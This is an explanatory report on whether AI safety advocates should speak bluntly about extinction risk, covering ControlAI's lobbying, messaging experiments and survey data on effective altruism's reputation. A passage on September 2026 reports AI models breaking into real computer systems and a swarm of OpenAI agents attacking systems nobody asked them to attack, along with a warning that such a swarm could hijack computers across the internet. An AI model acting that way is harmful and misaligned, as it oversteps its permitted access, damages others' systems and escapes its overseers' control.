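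Soares offered the book's advance praise as evidence that people are ready for blunt warnings. He and Yudkowsky had approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is a good result, but the sample is tiny and Soares chose whom to ask. Cold emails to famous people mostly went unanswered, most elected officials declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. Soares openly acknowledged all this, and that he had lost track of whom they had asked.

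The endorsers didn't necessarily agree with the title either. The book's website quotes some of them above an answer to the question *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, calls the issue "incredibly serious". R.P. Eddy, once a director on the National Security Council, tells readers to "demand the guardrails" and says he will keep betting on humanity. Someone who put the risk at 5 per cent could write either of these. The praise shows that serious people will discuss extinction in public, but we can't tell much from it about whether they accept that everyone will die.

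### The case for caution

Several people in the movement thought the book's claims were stronger than its arguments justified. Olvera (2026) noted in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that William MacAskill found the book disappointing. MacAskill thought it relied too much on comparing AI training with evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce, yet many people use contraception. He also thought it assumed a sudden jump in AI's abilities, which would leave little chance to learn from weaker systems. These objections are reasons to be less confident, but not to avoid the word "extinction", which MacAskill has used for years.

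Abi Olvera, a former diplomat who has worked on AI policy, wrote that people who think AI is more than 50 per cent likely to wipe out humanity are a loud minority. Most of the AI safety people she knows work on computer chips, cybersecurity, export controls or tests of how models fail, and they give nuanced answers when asked about doom. After many conversations, she suspects that more of the "doomers" privately see a real but smaller chance and "convey certainty to spur action".

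If she is right, they are doing what Leahy and Alfour condemned, but in the other direction. An adviser who puts the risk at 20 per cent but implies it is 95 misleads the minister, just as one who implies 1 does. Olvera's evidence is no better than theirs, because it also comes from private conversations and guesses about what people really think. But the temptation to exaggerate is easy to understand, and anyone who praises blunt speakers for their honesty should check that they believe what they say.

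Outsiders can also get the wrong idea when every speaker is sincere. If 20 out of 100 people in AI safety put the chance of catastrophe at 80 per cent and the other 80 people put it at 5 per cent, the average is 20 per cent. But if only the 20 talk about it in public, outsiders will think the field puts the chance at 80 per cent. Those with the lower estimate can't fairly blame the 20 for this if they have said nothing. Olvera, who made her own milder view public, complained that much of the movement isn't speaking up, so her argument is partly a case for more plain speaking by people with less dramatic views.

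The fear of losing access is harder to assess. Officials can stop inviting an adviser they find alarming or tiresome, and she may never learn why. She could then do less about the danger than a colleague who had kept quiet. Soares suspects that advisers often mistake their own embarrassment for the audience's disapproval. Surely both happen, but an adviser who keeps her access by never mentioning her main concern has to use that access to raise it at some point, and her silence will be harder to explain after five years.

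Failed predictions are a bigger problem for the bluntest speakers. If the adviser's 20 per cent is right, there is an 80 per cent chance that most people will survive and remember anyone who told them "AI will kill us all" as a crank. By her own estimate, then, saying this will probably discredit her. Being right would do little for her credibility, because hardly anyone would survive. A failed prediction may also discredit colleagues who said nothing of the kind, because outsiders rarely keep track of who predicted what.

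Giving odds, such as "one chance in five", is safer, though not entirely safe. A weather forecaster who gives a 20 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about twenty of them, but the future of AI will happen only once. People also tend to count a danger that doesn't arrive as a false alarm, whatever odds the speaker gave. Advocates can reduce this problem by also making smaller forecasts, such as what next year's models will be able to do, which listeners can check while it still matters.

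### Saying "extinction" to politicians

The most detailed evidence comes from ControlAI, a British campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. In September 2024 it began asking lawmakers to sign a short statement. The statement opens by citing Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads who have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It then describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The MPs and staff who first saw a draft predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

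*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met by May 2025 signed in support. García Martínez's follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports more than 100 supporters by February 2026. By then she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to their staff alone. About 42 per cent of the sample were MPs, 35 per cent sat in the House of Lords and 22 per cent came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

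This is good evidence that the word doesn't automatically end a conversation. It can't show that bluntness works better than caution, because nobody gave a similar group of lawmakers a vaguer statement and counted the signatures. Lawmakers who agree to a 45-minute briefing on AI are also more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. And the numbers come from ControlAI, whose own work they measure.

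ControlAI's method was also more careful than its reputation for bluntness suggests. García Martínez's briefings were plain about the danger, but she advised against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk", because the listener will ask "How so?" and a campaigner lacks the authority to answer convincingly. Instead, she showed lawmakers the 2023 statement by scientists and company heads and let them read the names. She also recommended that campaigners tell lawmakers how certain they are, admit when a question falls outside their expertise, and give every party the same message.

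By Leahy and Alfour's standard, even this statement may have been a little hedged. ControlAI wants a prohibition, but the statement contains only a call for regulation. García Martínez wrote that her team could discuss a prohibition more directly once lawmakers understood the issue. As with the minimum wage, asking for less than you want is fair as long as you tell anyone who asks what you do want. The statement also gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent could both sign it.

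lgonza and a co-author, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, compared the campaign with eight others. They counted 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, from more than 160 meetings, and found that 48.5 per cent of lawmakers who hadn't already supported the statement signed after a meeting. They judged ControlAI to be among the fastest and most efficient campaigns in recent British politics. They also disclosed that they belong to a volunteer community founded partly by ControlAI's staff, and that ControlAI commented on their draft.

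Their ranking depends a good deal on who is counted. Only 93 of the 125 sit at Westminster, and about 46 of those are MPs. That is 2.9 MPs a month over the 16 months in the comparison, the same rate as Zero Hour, a climate campaign that recruited 192 MPs in about five and a half years. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, recruited 87 in a year, or about 7 a month. ControlAI's subject was much less familiar than either of theirs, it started without contacts, and it asked for a public signature, which is a stronger commitment than many campaigns seek. But on MPs alone, its record looks respectable rather than extraordinary.

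The rise from one in three to nearly one in two isn't much evidence about wording either. García Martínez found that after 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, they began introducing their colleagues, so later meetings started with a recommendation from someone the lawmaker trusted. She also credited events outside the campaign, such as sexualised deepfakes, with making politicians take AI more seriously.

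The figures also don't show whether blunt campaigners lose access to people in power. lgonza and the co-author found that ministers held at least 530 meetings on AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. But ControlAI was mostly approaching ordinary MPs and peers, and the companies have far more staff and money. The gap would probably be large however politely ControlAI spoke.

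Its supporters have since done more than sign it. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, found politicians in London increasingly inclined to say yes, with the Labour peer Luciana Berger leading the effort through ControlAI. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to prevent superintelligence, but Pinsent Masons noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that such bills very rarely become law.

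### What experiments add

Experiments can supply the comparison group that ControlAI lacked. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total for their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described harms it already causes, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. On the whole, participants still cared more about present harms.

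This is fairly strong evidence against one reason for keeping quiet, the fear that talk of extinction crowds out everything else. The study did not test whether people trust the person who gives the warning, or whether ministers would engage with that person. Reading a headline is also very different from hearing the same message for years, particularly if nothing terrible has happened.

Some advocates think extreme warnings are useful even if few people accept them, because they make other advocates look reasonable. Social scientists call this a radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), using two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. They described a moderate group the same way to all participants but varied the radical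 group alongside it. Participants supported the moderates more when the radicals used extreme tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed less radical by contrast.

This effect may not help moderates in AI safety, because the radicals' tactics produced it and their agenda didn't. Yudkowsky and Soares have a radical agenda, but they pursue it by writing books and meeting officials. The experiments therefore offer little evidence that their views alone make milder researchers more persuasive. They also don't show that blunt speakers make moderates less persuasive. Participants were also judging groups they had just read about, whereas many officials have had years to form an opinion of the people who warn about AI.

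### When the company heads changed their tune

In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* looked back on a fear that had faded from public conversation as people started using AI for everyday tasks such as planning birthday parties. Six months later, the heads of the leading AI companies were discussing that fear in public, and an opinion that many advisers had been afraid to voice had suddenly become respectable.

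On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher formerly of OpenAI, resigned in a series of posts, writing that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time current Anthropic staff publicly endorsed the message, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) credited his letter with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. The letter can't have been the only cause, because both companies had admitted that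 summer that their models had broken into real computer systems.

Four days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the pace at which they make models more capable. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, common limits across democratic countries and, if possible, an understanding with authoritarian ones. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, had backed him within nine hours. But *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that some leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. President Trump rejected an international slowdown.

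By mid-September, calling for slower AI development had become a moderate position, shared by people building the technology, but calling for a halt was still seen as extreme. Amodei was careful to say that pacing "does not mean halting", and Berkowitz described Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI as the "more extreme alternative". Sanders was asking for roughly what Leahy and Alfour had wanted in 2023.

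This also changed how a minister would understand the adviser's three sentences. "One chance in five" sounds less eccentric now that company heads have warned of catastrophe. "AI raises important safety questions" has become more misleading, because a minister who reads the news will now think the adviser is less worried than Sam Altman. "AI will kill us all" is as exaggerated as before, though people may be more willing to believe it. Forlini cited a Politico poll from that month in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

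The blunt speakers may deserve only part of the credit for all this. Leahy and Alfour had hoped that safety staff and then company heads would say publicly what they believed, and in September some of them did. But Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Years of warnings may have helped people understand what such events meant, but the events would have alarmed many people anyway.

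Amodei also argued that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. This is a reasonable defence of his earlier position on when to slow down, but a weaker reason for anyone to have kept quiet. Governments can take years to agree, so people who thought a slowdown would eventually be needed had good cause to say so early.

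Listeners also have to consider who is speaking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the AI race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may lose less from a slowdown than its rivals, so Amodei could be sincere and still be badly placed to convince a sceptic. Coxon was giving up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies, so it is harder to see what he stood to gain.

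Amodei at least gave a warning that people will be able to check. In September 2026 he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking other people's computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If nothing like that has happened by September 2027, critics will probably call it a failed prediction. But he wrote only that it "could" happen, and he was proposing measures to prevent it, so a year without such an attack might mean that he was wrong, that the world was lucky, or that people acted on his warning.

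## What do surveys show about the movement's reputation?

Most Americans know too little about effective altruism to trust or distrust it. Only one or two in a hundred can explain roughly what it is, and most of them view it favourably. Members' trust in their own leaders fell noticeably after FTX collapsed. Much of the movement's activity shrank for two years before growing again in 2025. There seems to be no survey of the officials, journalists and large donors whose opinions may matter most.

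### Who has heard of it?

Pollsters can't measure awareness of effective altruism just by asking people whether they have heard of it, because both words are familiar and many people wrongly think they have heard the phrase. Between February and April 2025 the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults and weighted the answers to match the population. It estimated that 12 per cent of adults would claim to have heard of effective altruism. But 8 per cent claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had invented, compared with only 5 per cent for the real term "longtermism".

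The researchers therefore asked people who recognised the term whether they had a basic understanding of it, and asked those who said yes to explain it. The strict test required a clear reference to a core idea, such as doing the most good through charity or a career, or to a person or scandal connected with the movement. Definitions copied from the internet didn't count. The looser test also accepted vaguer answers that hinted at the right ideas. About 1 per cent of adults or slightly fewer passed the strict test, and 1 to 2 per cent passed the looser one.

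Even these figures may be too high, because a few false positives matter a lot when hardly anyone knows a term. If 1 per cent of people know it and 1 per cent of the rest pass the test by bluffing, about half of those who pass don't know it. In a survey of 6,130 Americans in April 2022, 10.4 per cent of those who passed the strict test also claimed to have heard of "gastronomic realism", an extremely obscure term, compared with 2.8 per cent of the whole sample. The researchers suspected that some people had looked up effective altruism before explaining it.

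Polls that don't check whether people understand the term "effective altruism" report much higher awareness than polls that do. In 2023 YouGov reported that 22 per cent of Americans were familiar with effective altruism and that 81 per cent of those approved of it. Rethink Priorities found that a similar share claimed to know the term, but most of them couldn't explain it.

| Date of survey | Claimed to have heard of it | Passed the looser test | Passed the strict test |
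|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| July to September 2024 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |
| February to April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | about 1% or less |

The surveys are much better evidence that awareness of effective altruism didn't jump than that it collapsed. They differed in their checks and possibly in whom they reached, and Rethink Priorities regards their results as broadly similar. Hardly anyone could say what effective altruism meant a year after FTX put its name in newspapers around the world.

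Far more Americans recognise the names in the FTX scandal than those of the movement's own organisations and thinkers. In 2025, 20 per cent said they had heard of Sam Bankman-Fried and 16 per cent of FTX, compared with 6 per cent for GiveWell and 4 per cent for Open Philanthropy. The figure for Doctors Without Borders was 63 per cent. William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom scored 1 or 2 per cent, about the same as an invented name. The survey didn't test whether people really knew who Bankman-Fried was, so the true figure for him is probably somewhat lower. Still, most Americans who remember him apparently don't connect him with a movement they could describe. Recognition of both him and FTX had also fallen by two or three percentage points in about six months.

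### What those people think of it

Among people who passed either test in 2025, 65 to 70 per cent had a positive view of effective altruism and 20 to 28 per cent a negative one, depending on the test. Rethink Priorities' summary of these results doesn't give the number of people they are based on, but it can't be large, since one to two per cent of 5,600 is between 56 and 112.

The usual margin of error for a percentage is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share and *n* the number of people. If 67 per cent are positive, the margin is about 12 points with 56 people and 9 points with 112. The strict test leaves perhaps 50 people and a margin of 13 points, so the true share could be anywhere from the mid-fifties to about 80 per cent. Weighting the answers usually widens the margin slightly. Even so, a majority would be positive unless too many of the 56 to 112 were guessing, since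 people who guess from the words alone will probably like the sound of them.

The summer 2024 survey allows a rough check on these numbers. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, the full report on that survey of 4,890 adults, mentions nine people who brought up FTX when explaining effective altruism. All nine had a negative view, and they made up over half of everyone with a negative view, so at most 17 people in the sample had one. If those people were about 22 per cent of those who passed the looser test, as *Pulse 2024* reported, then at most about 77 people passed it.

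With groups this small, large changes in opinion can go unnoticed. In 2024, 51 per cent of those who passed the strict test were positive and 38 per cent negative. By 2025 at least 65 per cent were positive, but the researchers couldn't distinguish the increase from chance. With 50 people in each survey, the share would have to move by about 20 points before anyone could be confident of a change. The surveys would therefore miss most of the shifts in opinion that a scandal or a government campaign might plausibly cause.

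It's also hard to know whether 20 to 28 per cent negative is a lot. When the 2025 results came out, a reader of the EA Forum asked the researchers to pose the same question about the Gates Foundation and Google, and they agreed it would be worth asking. Without such a comparison, it's unclear whether the movement has an unusual number of critics or about as many as any well-known charity.

### What FTX explains

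In 2025, people who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism lower than people who hadn't, averaging 4.4 against 5.6 under the strict test and 4.5 against 5.5 under the looser one. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one under the strict test in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The scale probably ran from 1 to 7, in which case even people who had heard of FTX were slightly favourable on average.

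The gap is therefore probably real, but FTX may not have caused it. People who remember a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange probably follow business and technology news, and may also have read about the manor house, the harassment or the fight at OpenAI. They may dislike the movement for one of those reasons, or they may have distrusted rich people's philanthropy long before these events.

The strict test also complicates the comparison, because anyone who described effective altruism as the thing Sam Bankman-Fried believed in passed automatically. Some of those people had presumably never heard of the movement before the fraud. In that case, FTX would have given the movement new critics without changing the mind of anyone who already liked it. The researchers made a similar point in the comments on their 2025 results. Most people with a negative view under the looser test knew about FTX,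 but that doesn't mean people with a positive view would change their minds if they learned about it.

An experiment could settle part of this. Researchers could describe the movement to a few thousand people, tell a random half about Bankman-Fried, and ask everyone to rate the movement. The two halves would be alike in every other way, on average, so any gap in their ratings would be due to the information. This would measure how much hearing the story lowers people's ratings, but not how many people have heard it.

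### Reactions to a description

Because so few people know the movement, Rethink Priorities also briefly described it to the respondents who did not. It told them that effective altruists use reasoning and evidence to find the best ways of doing good, and that they mostly support work on global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks such as AI. In 2025, 57 per cent of these respondents reacted positively, 36 per cent were neutral and 7 per cent reacted negatively.

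Sixty-seven per cent of Democrats viewed the movement positively, compared with 50 per cent of Republicans. Ten per cent of Republicans and 4 per cent of Democrats viewed it negatively, which leaves about 40 per cent of Republicans neutral. In 2024 the positive shares had been 73 and 59 per cent, so positive views had declined in both parties and the gap had grown from 14 points to 17. The decline came well before the Trump administration attacked the movement in September 2026.

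The gap between Republicans and Democrats probably has little to do with AI. In 2024 the two groups rated AI risk about equally important, but they disagreed more about global health and farm animals, both of which the description mentions. Democrats rated most causes higher than Republicans did. So a Republican who was lukewarm about the description may have been reacting to global health or farm animals, and might feel the same about any charity that works on them.

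The description is accurate but flattering, because it leaves out Bankman-Fried and doesn't require the listener to do anything. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans about a more demanding idea in 2024, most disagreed that it was both possible and morally good for most people in their country to give 10 per cent of their income to people in poor countries. Only about 2 per cent of donors said they used a recognised charity evaluator. People who like the description would listen politely to an effective altruist, but many of them would not donate.

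### Before and after the collapse

Polls of the general public from before and after November 2022 show no clear damage to the movement's reputation. In February and March 2023, Rethink Priorities found that few people had heard of the movement, and that about 99 per cent of those who had didn't mention FTX when asked about it. Their opinions remained positive and might have improved. But those who also knew about FTX rated the movement about 1.5 standard deviations lower, which would be a very large difference, though the estimate was very uncertain. The two results are compatible if only a small part of the group knew about FTX.

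The results from universities were similar. Researchers surveyed students between November 2022 and February 2023, when FTX's collapse was still recent news. Of the 233 who had come across effective altruism, 13 (5.6 per cent) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. In May 2023 the organisers of student groups reported very little concern about how others on campus saw them.

A forum reader who included indirect references to FTX counted 18 students, or 7.7 per cent. The reader's better objection was to the survey's questions, which asked students what effective altruism meant and where they had first heard of it. A student could answer both without mentioning FTX, even if it had made them think much less of the movement. The reader suggested asking students directly whether they had any concerns. Some students also hadn't yet heard the worst about FTX, because Bankman-Fried's trial was still months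 away.

Educated people have a disproportionate influence on the movement's reputation because they are much more likely to know of it. In April 2022, 11.7 per cent of Americans with a graduate degree passed the looser test, compared with 3.7 per cent of those who had only finished high school. Rethink Priorities' work on elite American campuses suggests that awareness there could average over 10 per cent. These campuses produce many future officials and journalists, so many people there have an opinion of effective altruism or know enough to form one quickly.

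### What members thought

Members had followed the FTX scandal closely, and most evidently blamed people and institutions more than the movement's ideas. In December 2022, Rethink Priorities and CEA surveyed 1,312 members about FTX. Thirty-one per cent had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders. Fifty-eight per cent said the crisis had given them concerns about its central organisations, and 55 per cent said the same about the community and its norms. Only 25 per cent had new concerns about its principles.

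Respondents also rated their current satisfaction with the community and recalled how satisfied they had been before FTX collapsed. The average fell by 0.54 points on a ten-point scale. This comparison is unreliable because people who feel let down may exaggerate how happy they used to be. But the main annual survey had opened before the collapse, and its daily satisfaction scores also fell afterwards. Keen members tend to answer early, which could have produced a decline by itself, but satisfaction fell among both keen and less keen members.

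The researchers first called the half-point drop significant but small, while several readers thought it large. One had only seen surveys of this kind produce results between about 7 and 9.5, since people who are really unhappy with a community probably leave it and don't answer its surveys. Among 951 people who gave both ratings, 43 per cent gave a lower score for the present, 53 per cent the same score and 4 per cent a higher one. The disappointment looks widespread but usually mild, since two thirds of those whose score fell lost a single point.

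Within weeks of the bankruptcy, 38 per cent of members said the crisis had made them less likely to associate themselves publicly with effective altruism. This is the best evidence of how common the drift towards calling oneself "EA-adjacent" was. A year later, 31 per cent reported that they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas.

Members who cared most about the long-term future were less worried by FTX than those who cared most about global poverty and mental health. Women and non-binary members were more worried than men. The most committed members were less worried than others about the principles but more worried about the leaders and central organisations, perhaps because they knew more about them.

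The December survey was too early to capture the whole effect, because it came before Bostrom's apology, TIME's report on harassment, and TIME's report that leaders had been warned about Bankman-Fried. Members' average satisfaction kept falling, from 7.16 in the *EA Survey 2022*, which mixed answers from before and after the collapse, to 6.77 when Rethink Priorities asked again in December 2023 and January 2024. Only about 12 per cent of members gave a 9 or a 10 in the later survey. One reader called 6.77 "damning with faint praise", since these people had chosen to belong to the movement. By then, satisfaction may already have been recovering from a lower point earlier in 2023.

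In the same Rethink Priorities survey, 41 per cent of respondents agreed that the movement had a "vacuum of leadership" and 22 per cent disagreed. Trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had fallen slightly further since 2022. Forty-six per cent wanted the community to change more in response to FTX than it already had, and 26 per cent did not.

All of these surveys miss people who left the movement. If the angriest 10 per cent of members quit and stop answering surveys, average satisfaction will rise even though nobody has become happier. The number of respondents fell from 3,567 in 2022 to 2,078 in 2024, perhaps because the movement shrank, members tired of surveys or fewer people heard about the survey.

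### What members did

Figures on behaviour avoid some of these problems, because they include people who left without explaining themselves. Most of the public ones turned downwards at the end of 2022:

- The movement's newsletter had been gaining about 290 subscribers a month. From December 2022 to September 2023 it lost about 150 a month.
- New pledges to give a tenth of one's income through Giving What We Can ran about 70 per cent lower in 2023 than in 2022.
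- The number of people giving through EA Funds, which pools members' donations, had grown year on year in every month since 2017. By September 2023 it was about 20 per cent lower than a year before.
- In October 2022 more than twice as many members had logged in to the EA Forum as a year earlier. By August 2023 that growth had stopped.

80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, was an exception, and its figures didn't show a big effect.

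The timing makes it very likely that FTX's collapse caused much of this decline, but damage to the movement's reputation was only one possible reason. The collapse also removed a large source of money, so organisations had less to spend on finding new people. Comparing with 2022 also makes the decline look larger, because publicity for MacAskill's book sent far more visitors than usual to the movement's website that year. Giving What We Can apparently also skipped its usual January pledge drive in 2023. These figures can't distinguish people who were put off from people the movement never reached.

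Google searches are one small clue to the movement's reputation. In early 2022, only one of the 19 searches that Google most associated with "effective altruism" was clearly negative ("effective altruism criticism"). In the summer of 2023, eight were, including "effective altruism cult".

Engagement with CEA's programmes went on declining moderately through 2024 and then recovered. CEA published the following counts in February 2026:

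| People who… | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| read three or more pages of the movement's website | 31,000 | 40,208 | +30% |
| clicked on a link in the newsletter | 12,354 | 14,535 | +18% |
| logged in to the EA Forum | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% |
| read at least 20 Forum posts and wrote something | 1,809 | 1,798 | −1% |
| finished an online course | 561 | 769 | +37% |
| attended a regional (EAGx) conference | 2,866 | 3,238 | +13% |
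| attended an EA Global conference | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |

CEA reported a 20 per cent rise for the regional conferences, but its own counts give 13 per cent. It also reported 135 per cent growth in highly engaged members of one set of local groups, but the increase from about 200 people to about 275 is 38 per cent. These errors don't change the general picture. The Forum is clearly the weak area. Growth came mostly from courses, events and the website, which also bring in newcomers.

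The movement's growth doesn't show that its reputation had recovered. If only one or two adults in a hundred know of a movement, it can grow for a long time among people who have no opinion of it. CEA had also decided to pursue growth after years of not doing so, and it spent more on marketing, although marketing was still only 4 per cent of its budget and its total costs hardly rose on a like-for-like basis. After one local group started advertising on Instagram, the share of its course applicants who had heard of effective altruism but never engaged with it rose from 41 to 64 per cent.

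Low public awareness also complicates CEA's 2025 strategy, which includes "improving the brand" among the things CEA should do for the whole movement. With the general public, CEA would mostly be introducing the movement. Repairing its reputation would matter more among the small group who already know the name, including members who have stopped using it.

Full-year figures for 2026 don't exist yet. The newsletter was about to pass 64,000 subscribers in February, and Robinson set a target of at least 10 to 15 per cent growth for the year, deliberately below what CEA had just achieved. The money going to GiveWell's charities has risen very quickly in 2026, but so much of it comes from Coefficient Giving that the rise shows little about what ordinary donors think.

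### Since September 2026

Awareness of effective altruism may well have risen since the Trump administration began attacking it by name and The Economist put it on its cover a few weeks later. But no pollster seems to have asked the public the same questions before and after and published the results. Rethink Priorities' figures from spring 2025 are still the best available, though they are more than a year and a half old.

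The only newer result comes from The Economist's article "How effective altruism conquered the world", published on 1 October. According to Singer, who has every reason to welcome the finding, the movement has majority support among people familiar with its tenets. Every earlier poll had also found a majority, so this is mild evidence that opinion hadn't collapsed by the end of September. Singer gave no percentages, so we can't tell whether support had risen or fallen.

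It is also unclear what "familiar with its tenets" means. If the pollsters asked people whether they knew the movement, most of those who said yes were probably wrong. If they read out a description first, they measured how people react to the description. A breakdown by party would also be more informative by now than an overall majority, because Republicans already viewed the movement less favourably than Democrats did in 2025, and people often take their opinion of something unfamiliar from politicians they trust.

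In late November, Puel's French guide to effective altruism still introduced it as the most influential and least known philosophy of the AI revolution. That description is a Paris editor's guess, not a poll result, but it is consistent with the American survey figures.

### Officials, journalists and donors

Opinion of effective altruism among influential people could have collapsed without showing up in any of these surveys. Suppose 20,000 Americans make AI policy, report on it or give large sums to influence it. That is about one adult in 13,000, so a random sample of 5,600 would probably not include any of them.

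There is good reason to think that technology workers, AI researchers and academics outside the movement might be more hostile to it than the public. They are much more likely to have heard of it, to know about FTX and to have read the stories that followed, and some of them lost money or reputation by trusting Bankman-Fried. In 2023 a forum reader guessed that people in these groups who knew the movement might think far worse of it than either members or the public did, and asked whether anybody planned to survey them. The person who replied wasn't aware of any such plan. Rethink Priorities has since said it would gladly survey groups like these if somebody paid for it.

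The available evidence is indirect. Government departments have insulted the movement in public, which they probably would not do if they expected it to harm them. Commentators on the left and right attack it in similar terms. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, wrote in November 2026 that its circle of concern "increasingly ends at other effective altruists". Two weeks later, *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (Atwell, 2026), a column on the conservative site Townhall, criticised the movement's morality for harming people. CEA has found that some candidates for communications jobs are nervous about the name. The 38 per cent of members who have become more reluctant to associate with the movement in public are presumably thinking of employers, colleagues and officials, because most of their neighbours have never heard of it.

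But columnists choose subjects they feel strongly about, so two hostile articles don't measure journalists' opinion, and neither does The Economist's cover. Some of these critics would also have disliked the movement without FTX. Jacobin objects to billionaires' philanthropy in general, and an official who wants faster AI development has reason to dislike people who want to slow it down. We would need to know what such people thought in 2021 to say that the movement's reputation fell among them, and few of them had any reason to think about effective altruism then.

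The movement's reputation is hardest to judge among donors. Fewer small donors gave through EA Funds after the collapse. The largest donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, are giving more than ever, but they helped build the movement and know it too well to depend on its reputation. Rich people who considered giving in 2023 and decided against it would be better evidence, but they have no reason to announce their decision.

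An annual survey of a few hundred congressional staff, technology reporters and foundation officers would reveal more about effective altruism's standing in Washington than another survey of 5,600 members of the public. It would ask respondents what they think of the movement and of two or three comparable ones. The survey would have been even more useful if someone had started it before September 2026.

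## How have opponents used the movement's reputation in disputes over AI policy?

Opponents have mostly used the movement's reputation to shift debate from a proposed rule to the people who support it. Their accusations have usually had some basis in fact, because effective altruists pay for a good deal of the advice that governments get on AI. In 2023 critics accused the movement of helping big AI companies avoid awkward rules, but by September 2026 the American government was accusing it of wanting to hold those companies back.

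### The fellows in Washington

In October 2023 the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon revealed that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, then about a year old. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Horizon trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- or two-year placements. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay people who work in Congress or the federal government.

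Lazzaro (2023) noted in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Chuck Schumer, who was leading the Senate's work on AI, relied on three other senators, each of whom had a Horizon fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require AI companies to have a licence, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and on the House and Senate committees that would help write the rules.

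Critics quoted in Politico feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant catastrophes and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, added that a licensing system would suit the companies in Open Philanthropy's network, because only a few firms could cope with it. Her economic reasoning is sound, since a licence that cost $5 million would barely affect OpenAI but would force a start-up with $3 million in the bank to close. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. But Bordelon's evidence showed only who paid the fellows and where they worked, not that anyone had told them to recommend licences.

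Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation and that Open Philanthropy had no say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. According to The New American, a right-wing magazine, he also said that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own legal entity. Both statements can be true, but the second suggests that the separation was fairly recent.

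Bordelon published two more reports that December. In one, he found that Open Philanthropy had given more than $15 million that year to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. In the other, he found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific association. The companies were doing much the same as Open Philanthropy, but had a more obvious financial interest in the result.

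The people Bordelon quoted also had a small stake, because researchers who study the present harms of AI compete with safety researchers for Congress's attention. Most of those quoted were worried about corporate power, a traditional complaint of the left. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, retold the story as one about a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

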